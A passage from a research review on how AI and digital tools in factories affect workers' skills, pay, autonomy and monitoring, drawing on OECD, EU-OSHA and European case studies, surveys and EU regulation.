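| Glass tiles, Canada | Measuring and cutting accurately | The machine |
| Maintenance, Austria | Finding the cause of a breakdown | The technician, with suggestions |
| Medical devices, US | Fitting the mesh onto the notches | The assembler, with a magnified image |
| Turbine blades | Classifying doubtful defects | A small group of inspectors |
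| Tyres, US | Dealing with faults the controls cannot correct | Experienced operators |

Managers' aims seem to have influenced how AI affected workers' skills. The glass company wanted to hire people without experience, the medical-device maker wanted to scrap fewer components, and the tyre company was worried about liability. Milanez argues that AI's effects on tasks depend partly on such choices. For example, the same language software can either answer customers directly or suggest answers to an employee. This supports work design theory.

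Technical limits also matter. The aerospace company keeps its inspectors partly because the system cannot handle the hardest blades. If a better model could inspect those blades, the company would have to decide whether to keep paying for the inspectors' expertise just to check the machine. The seven plants differ in too many other ways to show whether managers' aims or technical limits matter more.

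### Training, hiring and access to jobs

Shorter training made hiring easier for some firms. A Canadian maker of streetlights introduced a system that shows assemblers pictures of each step, such as where to run a wire. Training now concentrates on following these instructions, and the company has lowered the skill requirements for the job. A manager said the company could take people off the street and train them. Several interviewees said simpler jobs had allowed firms to recruit more women and more people who spoke little English. At one US plant, AI-based training videos with translated captions helped the company hire more Spanish-speaking workers.

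For these recruits, deskilling opened a job they could not have got before, as the expertise model predicts, but this does not ensure that they can then advance. A US medical-device manufacturer runs an internal course to help factory workers move into jobs such as planner or technician, partly because many of them are immigrants whose degrees US employers don't recognise. Quite a few workers have changed occupation through the course. But it takes only 18 people at a time, applicants need a recommendation from their manager, and far more people want to join than it can accept.

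In some manufacturing cases, companies moved older workers out of jobs that had come to require computer skills and hired younger people to do them. Interviewees tended to blame older workers' attitudes. Milanez warns that this may partly reflect managers' and developers' prejudices. One younger worker at the German appliance maker thought that colleagues needed more guided training.

Trade unions objected to the wider effects of simplifying jobs. A representative of a US manufacturing union complained that employers were replacing retiring skilled workers with younger, less skilled people, when the union wanted jobs that taught skills and paid enough to support a family. In Canada, members of the machinists' union IAMAW said in focus groups that short certificates for single tasks were replacing qualifications that covered a whole trade. These informed accounts describe how deskilling can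 spread through hiring without anyone losing a job, but they concern automation in general, and neither shows how much of the change was due to AI.

Milanez adds that losing a skill need not deskill the whole job. If workers no longer need a low-level skill and spend the time on more difficult work, the job may require more skill overall. This could be true of the Canadian assemblers who stopped watching stock levels. The case studies often include little detail about workers' other tasks, so some of the roughly nine reported decreases may not amount to deskilling, and skill may have risen or fallen in some of the cases reported as "unchanged". This caution applies less to the steel-rod and glass jobs, because interviewees described the remaining work, which was simple.

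### Pay and effort

Interviewees reported no change in the affected workers' pay in 84% of cases and an increase in 15%. These figures, like those for skill, combine finance and manufacturing cases. In a few cases, pay fell for new recruits. The Austrian steel-rod plant, for example, kept existing workers' wages the same but paid new workers less because the job required less skill. The average wage at such a plant would fall only as existing workers left, so a study that followed the same workers for a year would find no effect on pay.

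Most of the pay increases were in Austria, where collective agreements cover about 95% of workers. At one Austrian insurer, the agreement entitled staff to higher pay once they were handling more difficult cases. This suggests that workers need bargaining power as well as new skills to get a rise. But one Austrian company paid more to young recruits who could analyse data and did not retrain its current workers, because it thought they had too much to learn.

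The reports of more intense work came mainly from finance, where some firms had raised their targets after automating part of the job. There is less evidence from factories. A German sheet-metal manufacturer installed a camera system that recognises each finished part, enters it in the inventory and shows the worker where to put it. Workers had previously filled in the paperwork themselves, which gave them a rest from lifting. After the change they sorted parts faster but had fewer breaks from heavy work, so each hour of work took more physical effort. A developer at a Canadian manufacturer left about 10% of the easy work for people because they needed a mental break.

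Rising output is weaker evidence of extra effort. The owner of a Canadian company that cuts metal moulds for car parts said it used to sell $5 million of products with 75 employees and now sold about $20 million with 50. Sales per employee had risen about sixfold, but machines now did the cutting.

### Broader skills in European steel

Antonazzo, Stroud and Weinel (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion about skill than the Austrian rod plant would suggest. For *Smart manufacturing and tasks automation in the steel industry*, they collected 42 interviews and questionnaires from Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom in 2020 and 2021. They argue that automation has made steelworkers' role more complex even where it has reduced their number. Companies reported needing data analysis, problem-solving, communication and teamwork alongside traditional knowledge of metals and machines.

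One camera system can detect a one-millimetre scratch on a steel strip moving at ten metres per second, but an Italian automation manager explained that someone has to teach it which defects matter. If that person keeps showing it a harmless mark, it learns to treat the mark as important and uses computing power on it needlessly. At a Spanish maker of special steels, managers planned to automate rolling almost completely but leave final quality control to people, who would rework any faulty sections.

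Drawing on such cases, Antonazzo and colleagues argue that workers need to understand the production process well enough to reject an AI system's wrong recommendations. Older machines followed a fixed sequence, so workers mainly had to prevent breakdowns, but a system that learns from data can produce a recommendation that is plausible but wrong. They therefore propose placing tasks on a scale, from tasks a machine can do alone, through tasks that need monitoring and regular intervention, to tasks a person leads with the machine's help. This is more realistic than a strict division between routine and non-routine work.

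In a 2016 study of the car industry, the German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer found that a worker in charge of eight welding and handling robots intervened 20 to 30 times per shift, mostly to prevent failures. Someone who looked only at the robots' output would have missed this work. The finding comes from conventional automation, however, and a controller trained by machine learning might make some of those interventions itself.

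The steel study is much better evidence of what companies think they need than of what has happened to workers' jobs. Of the 42 responses, 33 came from steel producers' representatives and nine from trade unions. Antonazzo and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no shop-floor workers. Many of the answers were about the future, and some came from heads of training centres, who have professional reasons to emphasise training. It is also unclear who teaches the scratch detector. If an engineer does, the plant needs more skill even though the operator's job may need less.

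### German firms and the WIRKsam project

Milanez cites a 2022 study of two German firms by Fleck, Graus and Klinger, which found no effect of AI on employment. People who had used one firm's chatbot said it knew little and gave generic answers, and they felt secure in their jobs because humans were still better. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so workers who felt secure for that reason may no longer.

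German researchers have more recently tried to involve workers while AI systems are still under development. Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *Look*, describe WIRKsam, a project developing AI for twelve uses in companies, including fabric production, metal forming and machine assembly. Workers and other staff can try prototypes before a company adopts the finished system. The project's stated aim is to improve jobs, so its companies are probably not typical of firms that buy AI.

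One of the twelve systems is for a manufacturer of textiles that doctors implant in patients. Many machine settings affect the quality of the yarn, and experienced operators know from practice how to choose them. The project aims to turn this knowledge into a model that helps people set the machine. Schiffer and colleagues suggest that such a system could pass expertise from one generation of workers to the next. They also recognise that specialists might feel less competent if the AI takes over their decisions, or more valued because it depends on what they know.

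The second possibility may not last once the model works. New operators might learn from the system why a certain yarn needs a slower speed, or they might simply accept the recommended speed. Schiffer and colleagues raise questions about competence, autonomy and professional identity but report no measured effects on skill. The researchers are present before the systems go into ordinary use, so they could record how well operators now set the machine by hand and how long newcomers take to learn, rather than relying on memory as the OECD teams did.

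### Operators and foremen in Dutch workshops

Studies that describe "workers" as one group can miss a division among them. For *Jobs and Skills of Production Workers at Manufacturing SMEs*, Nijland, Trotta and colleagues (2025) interviewed a manager and a production worker at each of six small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers, visited the workplaces, and interviewed seven outside experts. Three of the firms used systems that the researchers labelled AI to schedule work or control a group of robots. The others used robots to bend or laser-cut metal, in some cases with sensors that monitored maintenance and quality.

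Two jobs had emerged. A larger group of machine operators loaded and ran the equipment. A few people, whom the researchers call foreman-production workers, understood the whole production process and handled programming and faults, which had previously been the operators' responsibility. If the foremen could not fix a problem, the firm called the machine's manufacturer.

The interviewees said the operators' jobs involved little variety, complexity or problem-solving and gave little feedback on performance. They rated the foremen's jobs highly on all four. Neither group had much freedom within a production process, because the machine set the steps. Operators often started a large order at the end of the day, left the robots to run overnight and checked the products in the morning.

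This helps reconcile the steel companies' demand for broader skills with the simpler jobs in some OECD cases. A manager who says the plant needs more problem-solving may be thinking of the foremen, while most people on the shop floor are operators. It also adds to Kelley's finding that small firms in the 1980s gave blue-collar workers the most opportunity to program their machines. Only a few production workers in these Dutch firms still program.

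The evidence that operators have been deskilled is limited. Nijland and colleagues describe deskilling as a potential effect, and they did not measure the jobs before the machines arrived. They interviewed only six production workers, so their description of each role depends on those six and on what managers said about other workers. One of the six thought the tasks were much the same as ten years earlier, only faster. Since half of the firms had no system labelled as AI, robots may explain the division as well as AI does.

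The managers said that most operators lacked the skills to program machines or trace faults. This may be true, but operators can't learn to deal with faults if the firm sends every one to a foreman. The German pump maker in Willemsen and colleagues' study instead let operators make adjustments that had previously required a machine setter. In the Dutch firms, operators who wanted to learn had plenty of support from colleagues and managers. But the experts said that moving up would also require practices such as involving operators in designing the technology, giving them feedback on the job and letting them adapt the work process, and the firms rarely mentioned any of these.

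## Case studies of autonomy and monitoring in plants

The OECD's interviewees mostly described what a job now requires. Other researchers have asked who decides the order and pace of the work, and how much of it managers can see. They usually start with records from tools and machines, because much shop-floor monitoring begins as a by-product of quality control.

### How a record of a product becomes a record of a person

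To check that the bolts holding a seat are tight, a carmaker can use an electronic wrench that logs the time, the turning force and the number of turns for each bolt, and store the log under the car's identification number. If a fault appears two years later, the company can recall the affected cars instead of the whole model. Tracing the product this way doesn't require recording the worker's name.

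*Risks and opportunities of AI-based worker management systems*, a 2024 case study for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes how a Belgian car plant links operators to the cars they work on. Operators log in on a handheld device when they arrive at a workstation and scan the code of the first car they work on, then scan the last one when they leave. Radio tags show where each car is on the line. By combining these records, the plant can work out who worked on which car, and when. Connected tools and scanners time the tasks to a fraction of a second.

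A plant can record an operator's work without evaluating the operator. To evaluate someone, a manager or a program has to add up that person's records, compare them with a target or with colleagues' records, and attach a consequence such as a bonus or a warning. Suppose one operator has to retighten 4% of bolts when the average is 2%. A quality engineer might trace this to a worn fixture at that station, or a manager might put the 4% in the operator's file. Both uses rely on the same data and equipment, so workers can't tell from the equipment alone what managers will do with the data.

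The same signals can also control the work as it happens. A light can show which part to pick up next, or a wrench can lock until the operator corrects a mistake. This reduces autonomy even if no manager looks at the log.

### Wrenches and production software near Bologna

Moro, Rinaldini and colleagues (2019), in *Control in the era of surveillance capitalism*, did about a year of fieldwork at seven firms in the "Motor Valley", an engineering district around Bologna. Union delegates helped the researchers get into the plants, but they also interviewed managers, technical staff and workers who were not union members. The study concentrated on digital torque wrenches and manufacturing execution systems, programs that connect a plant's machines, plan production and show progress in real time.

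The wrenches imposed a fixed sequence. A screen showed a dot for each screw, which turned green when the operator had tightened it correctly. If the dot turned red, the operator had to undo the screw and tighten it again before the wrench would work on the next one. Assemblers had previously been able to vary the order or turn a screw one degree too far without anyone minding. One said the few seconds lost each time mattered over a whole day. But he also valued the proof that he had done the job properly: "if it gives you the green, you are okay, no discussion".

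Machine operators kept a little more freedom. Some could still slow a machine down when they thought it necessary. They could also stop for up to five minutes before they had to enter a reason. A timekeeper, who measures production times, said that he used to have to be in the workshop to monitor stoppages, and that the software was "like having a timekeeper for each machine". With this software, the machinists in Noble's study would have found it harder to slow their machines unnoticed.

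Screens along the assembly lines also showed workers one another's errors and delays. One operator approved because he could see when a colleague needed help, but Moro and colleagues found that many others distrusted the new controls.

Moro and colleagues did not find any firm that used the data to rank individual workers and then reward or punish them, so managers could have monitored people much more closely than they did. However, workers in almost all the plants said that the pace had increased. The most dramatic increase came from an operator whose daily output had risen from 7 pieces to 130, but this is poor evidence of extra effort because a robot had joined the process. They conclude that the technology tended to reduce autonomy and made more control possible, but that the organisation of each plant determined how much control managers exercised.

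### More discretion but not more autonomy

*Workers' intervention authority in Italian 4.0 factories* (Cirillo, Rinaldini and colleagues, 2018) looks more closely at what workers could decide. It analyses 31 interviews with workers and six with managers and technical staff at a Toyota forklift factory, the motorcycle maker Ducati and the sports car maker Lamborghini. It separates discretion, which is choice within limits set by somebody else, from autonomy, which is the power to set one's own rules. Most questionnaires define autonomy less strictly and would count some of this discretion as autonomy.

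Workers had generally gained discretion but not autonomy. The gains in discretion varied between departments, and the digital wrenches had reduced it on assembly lines. In all three factories, the team leader decided whether to stop the process when a worker saw a defect, although Toyota's production method is famous for letting workers stop it themselves. A worker at the Toyota plant explained that he could press a button to call his team leader, who then decided whether to stop the line.

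Under job rotation, workers learned several stations and liked the relief from monotony, but managers decided who moved where. All three firms collected suggestions for improvement, though a Ducati worker said that most were not considered. The Toyota plant encouraged workers to use their initiative while cutting the time they had for each task.

*Technology vs. workers* (Cirillo, Rinaldini and colleagues, 2021), the later journal article, finds that Industry 4.0 reduces workers' room for autonomy and increases managers' control. This is a harsher conclusion than the earlier paper's, though both apparently studied the same three high-tech automotive factories. The evidence on the wrenches supports it for assembly work. The job rotation and team meetings in the earlier paper better fit that paper's milder conclusion, since they gave workers somewhat more to decide without letting them change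 the rules.

Managers in these factories evaluated workers largely by their own judgment. Department heads made the final decisions on promotions and prizes, and workers often found the criteria unclear or unfair. Lamborghini issued formal report cards, but some workers did not know what the company did with them. Workers used to this sort of evaluation might reasonably welcome more measurement.

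The Italian studies overlap, so they support one another less than their number suggests. Moro and colleagues state that their article draws largely on the 2018 paper. Three of the eight plants in Moro and Virgillito's *Towards the factory 4.0?* (2021) are the Toyota, Ducati and Lamborghini factories, with the same total of 31 interviews. The metalworkers' union FIOM was also closely involved in the research, which gave the researchers good access to the shop floor but may have influenced which problems workers talked about.

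### How much was AI and how much was lean production

Very little of this technology was AI. A digital wrench compares a measurement with a limit an engineer has set, and production software mostly follows rules people have written. Of the three factories in the 2018 paper, only Lamborghini's was using big-data analytics, and only at an early stage.

Lean production probably explains more. This way of organising a factory, derived from Toyota's, removes stocks, waiting and unnecessary movement so that each part arrives just when someone needs it. That leaves little slack in the production flow, whether or not the plant uses AI.

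Moro and Virgillito give several examples from fieldwork between 2016 and 2018. The Toyota plant had little automation but had sharply cut the time each station had per forklift. In 2007 its inspection department had three stations with 19 minutes each, and by the time of the study it had five with six and a half minutes each. If each forklift spent the full time at every station, its inspection had shrunk from 57 minutes to about 33. At a Maserati plant in Grugliasco, the company began to deliver parts to each station in the order that assemblers needed them. This reduced walking and made the job less tiring, but workers spent the saved time on more assembly. Workers at an Alfa Romeo plant in Cassino estimated that tasks filled almost 100% of their working time, up from 80% in the 1990s and early 2000s.

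Moro and Virgillito conclude that Industry 4.0 continued the trend towards lean production rather than starting a new one. Their evidence supports this, but it is not a reason to worry less about newer systems. A system with fixed rules can flag a machine that has stopped for more than five minutes. A model trained on years of such records could estimate which operators are likely to fall behind, and managers could act on the estimate before anything had gone wrong.

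### A Belgian car plant and an Italian parts supplier

*Digital technologies for worker management* (Pesole and Cetrulo, 2024), a more recent study for EU-OSHA, compares the Belgian car plant with a small factory near Naples. EU-OSHA calls the systems in both plants AI-based worker management, but Pesole and Cetrulo deliberately include software that follows fixed rules. Neither case study describes a learning system that rates workers.

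| | Belgian car plant | Italian parts supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 7,000 | 49 |
| Yearly output | Over 200,000 cars | About 6.8 million gearbox rings |
| Organisation | A moving line that produces a car about every 60 seconds | Workstations where one operator can do all the steps |
| Task allocation | Software fixes the sequence and timing in advance; lights, voice commands or screens guide many tasks | The production manager assigns work, which appears on a monitor |
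| Representation | Trade unions | No union, but two elected representatives |
| Interviews | 17, including 3 operators | 13, including 3 operators |

The Belgian company divides each job into movements such as taking a step or picking up a part. Software gives each movement a standard time in units of 36 milliseconds. An operator has one minute for each car, or about 1,667 units. If a station's movements add up to 1,500 units, they take 54 seconds, which is a workload of 90%. If managers then add a 200-unit movement, the total rises to 61.2 seconds, or 102%, and the software displays a warning. Managers can still choose a workload above 100% and move people between stations more often to compensate.

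The standard times are based on a hypothetical average operator, but some people find the same workload much harder than others do. The company does not systematically check how this affects them. Apart from the software, the method resembles Frederick Taylor's scientific management.

According to EU-OSHA, operators on the line have little or no autonomy. Logistics workers who drive small tractors have slightly more, because they can choose the order of their deliveries unless the system marks one as urgent. Operators said that lights and voice commands helped them avoid mistakes, but some of their superiors worried that people who relied on these prompts stopped paying attention.

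The system seems to put the most pressure on some team leaders. They have to resolve every alert from their station, and the software reports unsolved problems to higher levels, ultimately to the chief executive. A faulty sensor can generate one alert after another. One team leader had slept badly because of stress at a previous workstation. When new to the job, a logistics worker who took spoken instructions through a headset had continued to hear the voice after work.

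Managers decided to use performance data mainly to solve quality problems rather than to discipline people, partly because workers were hard to replace. None of the operators interviewed objected to the data collection, and they saw the data as an objective standard. EU-OSHA warns that people who suffered under the system may have left or been on sick leave. It also suggests that workers and their representatives may not have understood how much data the company collected or how the company could misuse it.

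One use of the records could help workers keep their skills. If an operator has not worked at a station for a long time, the software alerts the team leader, who can schedule practice there. Bainbridge recommended regular practice for a different reason, but the principle is similar.

The Italian supplier coats metal rings for gearboxes. EU-OSHA's *AI-based worker management in an automotive parts manufacturer in Italy* describes how operators log in with a badge and see their assignment and any problems from the previous shift. They complete checklists before starting, and the system reminds them to record quality statistics about every two hours. At the end of the shift, the system automatically sends the production manager the output figures for each workstation. Because operators usually work alone in closed cells, these figures may come close to measuring each operator's output.

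Workers saw the production data as a means of communication, not surveillance. People at all levels could see it, and workers had suggested improvements to the software's interface while the company was developing it. Operators also felt more autonomous because they could read their assignments on a monitor without talking to a supervisor, even though they knew that the production manager still made the decisions.

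They had real influence over some other matters. The company paid for ideas it adopted, and paid double for those that improved health and safety. The results included benches that adjust their height automatically and a device that positions rings in a hot press so that workers are less likely to burn themselves.

Digital tools made work more intense in both plants. The Italian company responded by adding a daily break. At the Belgian plant, total break time had recently fallen from 45 to 30 minutes per shift because workers had voted for the change in an online referendum, not because of the software. Some workers disputed the referendum result.

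EU-OSHA's Belgian case study also describes a kind of upskilling among operators, who became able to work faster and maintain quality under pressure. This is better understood as work intensity, since the description doesn't indicate that the job required more knowledge or judgment. In the Italian plant, operators handled more varied work and used the digital tools extensively, which is stronger evidence of upskilling. But Pesole and Cetrulo report concerns that reliance on the system could weaken workers' memory and quick thinking.

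### Whether participation explains the difference

Pesole and Cetrulo attribute much of the Italian workers' better experience to participation. They acknowledge that the companies' sizes and positions in the supply chain may have influenced how managers treated workers, but they give these differences too little weight.

One worker in a cell can finish a ring because it is small, but a car has to pass hundreds of workers. On a line that moves every 60 seconds, nobody can take an extra 20 seconds without holding up the others. The Italian company had begun replacing single-task jobs with integrated workstations in 2008 and introduced its digital tools gradually. Much of the variety in its jobs therefore came from redesigning production rather than from how it introduced the software.

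Each company's customers also gave it commercial reasons to design jobs as it did. The Italian supplier has to adapt when carmakers change their orders, so it needs operators who can move between workstations and solve problems. The Belgian company earns its money from a fast, steady flow, and it trains operators for at most four stations because it thinks learning more would slow them down.

Moro and Virgillito's Italian plants allow a rough check, because they differ in pace, product and worker involvement while sharing the same country.

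| Plant | Time per workstation | Worker involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lamborghini, sports cars | 37 minutes (vehicles), 75 minutes (engines) | Monthly team meetings and a formal suggestion scheme |
| Ducati, motorcycles | 22 minutes | Weekly to monthly meetings, varying by department |
| Toyota, forklifts | 6.5 minutes (inspection) | Accepted team meetings, but a weak suggestion scheme |
| Grugliasco, Maserati cars | 6.25 minutes | Little organised teamwork |
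| Cassino, Alfa Romeo cars | About 1 minute | Rare meetings and few suggestions |

Participation was generally greater where workers had more time, so the two are difficult to separate. The most useful comparison is between the Toyota and Maserati plants, where the times were similar. Toyota's workers had more organised meetings, but people at both plants reported that work had become more intense. This suggests that participation doesn't prevent intensification, although one figure comes from inspection and the other from assembly.

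Management at the Belgian plant systematically consulted the unions before introducing digital tools, and team leaders and safety advisers took part in the last stages of setting a station's workload. The Italian plant had no union. If participation made the difference, it was probably workers' direct influence on tools and workstations rather than formal representation.

Pesole and Cetrulo also call staff turnover extremely high in Belgium, but about 20 departures a week from a workforce of 7,000 is roughly 15% a year, including retirements. They state that agency workers made up almost half of the workforce, but the share is about 10% in the Belgian case study in their appendix. If the lower figure is correct, the plant's workforce was much more stable than their comparison implies.

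Participation convincingly explains particular safety improvements and why Italian workers trusted the data, but it is a weak explanation for the difference in autonomy. A fairer test would compare two car lines with the same cycle time, only one of which let operators help decide the sequence and workload.

### Wearables and cameras

Wearable devices can record movements that a machine would not. In a 2024 study that Pesole and Cetrulo summarise, Krzywdzinski, Evers and Gerber compared data glasses, smart gloves and smartwatches at 16 German manufacturers in the car, electronics, steel and transport industries. Companies whose production relied on repetitive manual labour used the devices to standardise tasks and reduce what workers had to know. Workers gained skills where production relied on expensive machinery, but risked more intense work.

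The difference seems to come from what each company needed from its workers. An operator who looks after several machines can prevent expensive stoppages by noticing a problem early, so the company benefits from sending that person more information. A worker who repeats the same short task mainly affects costs through speed and errors. This fits work design theory, because similar devices led to different jobs, but it also shows that managers' choices follow the economics of production. Union strength and workers' involvement in assessing the risks also varied among the companies.

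Some wearables are meant to protect health. The Italian supplier has worked with a hospital on shirts that detect the most strenuous movements, even though its workstations were all well within the legal limits. Such a shirt could also show who moves slowly or rests often. Whether it becomes a monitoring device depends on who receives the data and whether the data identify individual workers.

A wrench produces data only while someone is using it, but a camera can also record what an assembler does between operations, such as stretching or talking. Software that checks posture or protective equipment needs much the same images as software that measures idle time.

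A camera can also change how physically demanding a job is, even when it isn't used to evaluate workers. At the German sheet-metal manufacturer, it eliminated paperwork that had given workers a rest from lifting. Automated inspection and monitoring therefore raise two separate questions: what the images reveal about a person, and what happens to the time the camera saves.

In a second German study, at a logistics company, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling found no evidence that surveillance increased after the company introduced algorithmic management. They did find that the company extracted knowledge from workers when it analysed the data, which could make the workers' active involvement less important. This finding is closer to Braverman's concern about who holds the knowledge than to concerns about surveillance.

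### What unions and works councils can negotiate

Workers' representatives can intervene at each stage between the recording of tool data and a decision about a worker. They can ask a company to delete the link between log-ins and tool records after a set time, or to report results by shift instead of by name. They can limit who sees individual data and rule out its use for rankings or discipline. Protecting autonomy requires different clauses, such as a worker's right to override a recommendation, stop a machine or pause for a certain time without giving a reason.

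Their power to obtain such terms varies by country. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment that monitors workers' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this rule to any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if that is not its purpose. The council can therefore negotiate terms before the equipment records any data.

Italian unions have had less influence over technology. *Trade unions’ responses to Industry 4.0 amid corporatism and resistance* (Cirillo, Rinaldini and colleagues, 2023) explains that unions won rights in the late 1970s to information about investment and new technology, but used them unevenly. When lean production arrived, managers usually introduced teamwork and reward schemes without negotiating them. The Bologna area was unusual in having joint technical commissions on work organisation from the early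 1990s.

The clearest example of a negotiated limit comes from one of the seven firms that Moro and colleagues studied. Workers there quickly recognised that the production software could track individuals, and an agreement banned its use for measuring individual productivity or for discipline. It is unclear whether the ban changed what managers did, because the researchers found no individual rankings at the other firms either. The agreement's main value may be to stop managers from changing their minds later, a protection that the Belgian workers lacked.

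Limits on data also don't stop a tool from controlling the sequence of work. Moro and colleagues found that autonomy tended to fall even though the plants had strong unions. The Belgian unions had largely accepted the systems as necessary in a competitive market, and in some cases as a more objective way to assess performance. Workers at other plants in the same group were less accepting of how the company used data, so the technology alone does not explain why the Belgian unions accepted the systems.

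Consultation is worth more if representatives understand the system. The union at Kongsberg had its own computer specialist, and Cirillo and colleagues describe how the metalworkers' union at Volvo organised training around the needs of the workshops. By the late 1990s, unions at Volvo were making their own proposals about new models. Such cases were rare even in Sweden. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that involvement in technology can either renew workers' influence or draw unions towards managers' goals.

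None of these case studies isolates the effect of representation. The most direct evidence on overrides is still a questionnaire by Burgert and colleagues, in which workers with a veto reported feeling more autonomous. A convincing test would follow similar plants before and after an agreement and record how often workers used their veto, since a formal veto is worth little if using it costs them their production bonus.

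### EU rules on workplace monitoring

Two main sets of EU rules apply to these systems. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018 and covers data about an identifiable worker whether or not the employer uses AI. A wrench log becomes personal data once the plant can connect it to a log-in. The employer must have a specified purpose for collecting the data and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose, which gives workers a legal argument if the employer uses quality records in a disciplinary case. The regulation also limits the use of software to make decisions with serious effects on a person, such as dismissal, without real human involvement.

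Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a camera system that judges whether an assembler looks bored, but not one that detects fatigue, which the Act does not treat as an emotion.

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act gives representatives a right to information but not a veto, though countries and collective agreements can grant stronger rights.

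These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as worker management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The ban on emotion recognition still applies.

Even after 2027, the Act may not cover much of the equipment in these case studies. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes the torque wrenches near Bologna and the Belgian alerts that are escalated towards the chief executive. The Act may also not cover a line-balancing program that gives every operator the same standard times, because such a program does not allocate work by personal traits. For systems the Act does not cover, workers will have to rely on data protection law, national labour law and whatever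 their representatives can negotiate.

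## Surveys of workers and employers

Surveys can show how many workers have experienced a change in their jobs, which a case study of one plant cannot. This requires a representative sample and questions about things respondents can judge. An operator can tell whether the pace of work has increased, but may not know whether AI is the reason, and can only guess how long a newcomer would now need to learn the job.

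### What factory workers told the OECD

Two surveys that the OECD commissioned in early 2022 provide the most detailed answers from factory workers and managers. *Main findings from the OECD AI surveys of employers and workers* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) presents the results. The surveys covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Interviewers telephoned managers at companies with at least 20 employees, and workers answered online through panels of people paid to take surveys.

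Across the two sectors, 79% of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance and 63% said they enjoyed their job more, according to slides by Pearson (2025), an OECD official. The figures below are for manufacturing alone and come from two chapters of the OECD's 2023 *Employment Outlook* (*Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness* and Lassebie's *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence*) and from the web page *AI and work*.

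| What manufacturing workers reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI has increased the pace of their tasks | 77% | AI users |
| AI has given them more control over the order of tasks | 59% | AI users |
| AI has given them less control over the order of tasks | 21% | AI users |
| AI helps them make decisions | 56% | AI users |
| AI has improved their mental health | 55% | AI users |
| AI has made their manager treat them more fairly | 43% | AI users |
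| AI has made some of their skills less valuable | 45% | AI users |
| AI manages them | 7% | Workers at companies with AI |
| The company's AI collects data on them or their work | 39% | Workers asked about data collection |
| Data collection puts them under more pressure to perform | 56% | Workers who reported data collection |

The rise in pace is the most striking result, but faster work is not always more intense. A technician who finds a fault in ten minutes instead of an hour works faster, perhaps with less effort, while an assembler who has to finish more units per shift probably has to try harder. The OECD asked only how AI had changed the pace at which people performed their tasks, so both workers would give the same answer.

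Lane and colleagues suggest that faster work need not be more stressful, because it often came with more control over the order of tasks. This is possible, but order is only one part of autonomy. A technician might choose which of three machines to visit first but have no say in how many visits to make in a shift.

The OECD survey is good evidence that many people in manufacturing companies felt more in control after AI arrived, but it doesn't show that assemblers did. Its respondents included people who used AI to analyse data or plan production, who had more freedom to gain. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies of Italian factories, where assemblers had to follow a fixed sequence set by digital wrenches. Most of the tools in those factories were not AI, and assemblers were only one group of workers there.

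### Less valuable skills and more educated workers

Nearly half of the AI users in manufacturing said AI had made some of their skills less valuable. Lassebie reports that the share was 51% among those who said AI had automated some of their tasks. The OECD case studies suggested a smaller problem, with interviewees reporting lower skill requirements in only 9% of cases.

The case studies relied mostly on managers' answers about the whole job, while the survey relied on workers' answers about particular skills. If an inspector no longer needs to spot scratches but now has to work out what is causing them, one of the inspector's skills has lost value, but the job may require more skill overall. The survey result is therefore consistent with deskilling, upskilling or neither.

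More than half of employers that had adopted AI said it had increased their need for highly educated workers, according to the OECD's *AI and skills* (2026), which uses the 2022 data. A chart in Capgemini's *AI and Work* shows that these answers came from 743 firms, which is about 36% of those surveyed.

A plant may need more educated workers only because its mix of jobs has changed, as at the hypothetical castings plant that cut inspectors and hired technicians.

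The US Census Bureau asked more directly about skill in its 2019 Annual Business Survey of more than 300,000 firms. Firms using AI, robots or any of three other kinds of technology were asked whether each had raised, lowered or not changed the skill level of their workers. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) found that these firms tended to report higher skill requirements, while effects on the number of workers were small or unclear.

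The survey is useful evidence because it is large and because firms could have answered that skills had fallen. But each firm gave a single answer for all its workers. A company that simplified 50 operators' jobs and hired three engineers to maintain the system might well answer that skill had risen, especially if the person filling in the form worked with the engineers. The survey also predates most of the AI that factories now use.

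### Workers whom AI manages

The OECD tried to distinguish people who work with AI from people who are managed by it. Only 7% of manufacturing workers at companies that use AI said AI managed them. Some of these workers may have had their tasks assigned automatically, while others may only have known that their supervisor received recommendations from software. The 7% excludes anyone who was unaware of such a system.

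Across the two sectors, workers managed by AI were less likely than other AI users to report benefits, particularly for their own performance. Most of them still said they enjoyed their job more. In manufacturing, they were less likely than other users to say AI had increased their control over the order of tasks. In finance they were more likely to say this, so having an algorithm allocate work does not always reduce autonomy.

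In manufacturing, workers managed by AI were about as likely as other AI users to say their work had become faster (76% and 78%). In finance, the figures were 85% and 74%. One plausible reason is that machines and production targets already set the pace for many factory workers, so software that assigns tasks has little further effect on it.

The manufacturing comparison is based on few people. If half of the 5,334 workers were in manufacturing and all of them worked at companies with AI, the 7% would be about 187 people. In a group that small, chance could easily move the result by six percentage points in either direction. Respondents could also choose more than one description of how they dealt with AI, so a person managed by it might also use it.

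Data collection was far more common than management by AI. It was reported by 39% of manufacturing workers, though for many of them the records may serve only to trace faulty products. Still, the OECD reports that 56% of this group felt more pressure to perform, 51% worried about privacy and 51% feared that the data would lead to decisions biased against them. These shares imply that about 22% of the manufacturing workers asked had their data collected and felt more pressure as a result.

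Managers at the Belgian car plant mostly used performance data to solve quality problems, and the operators interviewed there did not object. The OECD's results, however, suggest that data collection often puts pressure on workers. They don't show how much of this pressure comes from what managers have done with the data and how much from what workers think managers might do.

### Production workers and office staff

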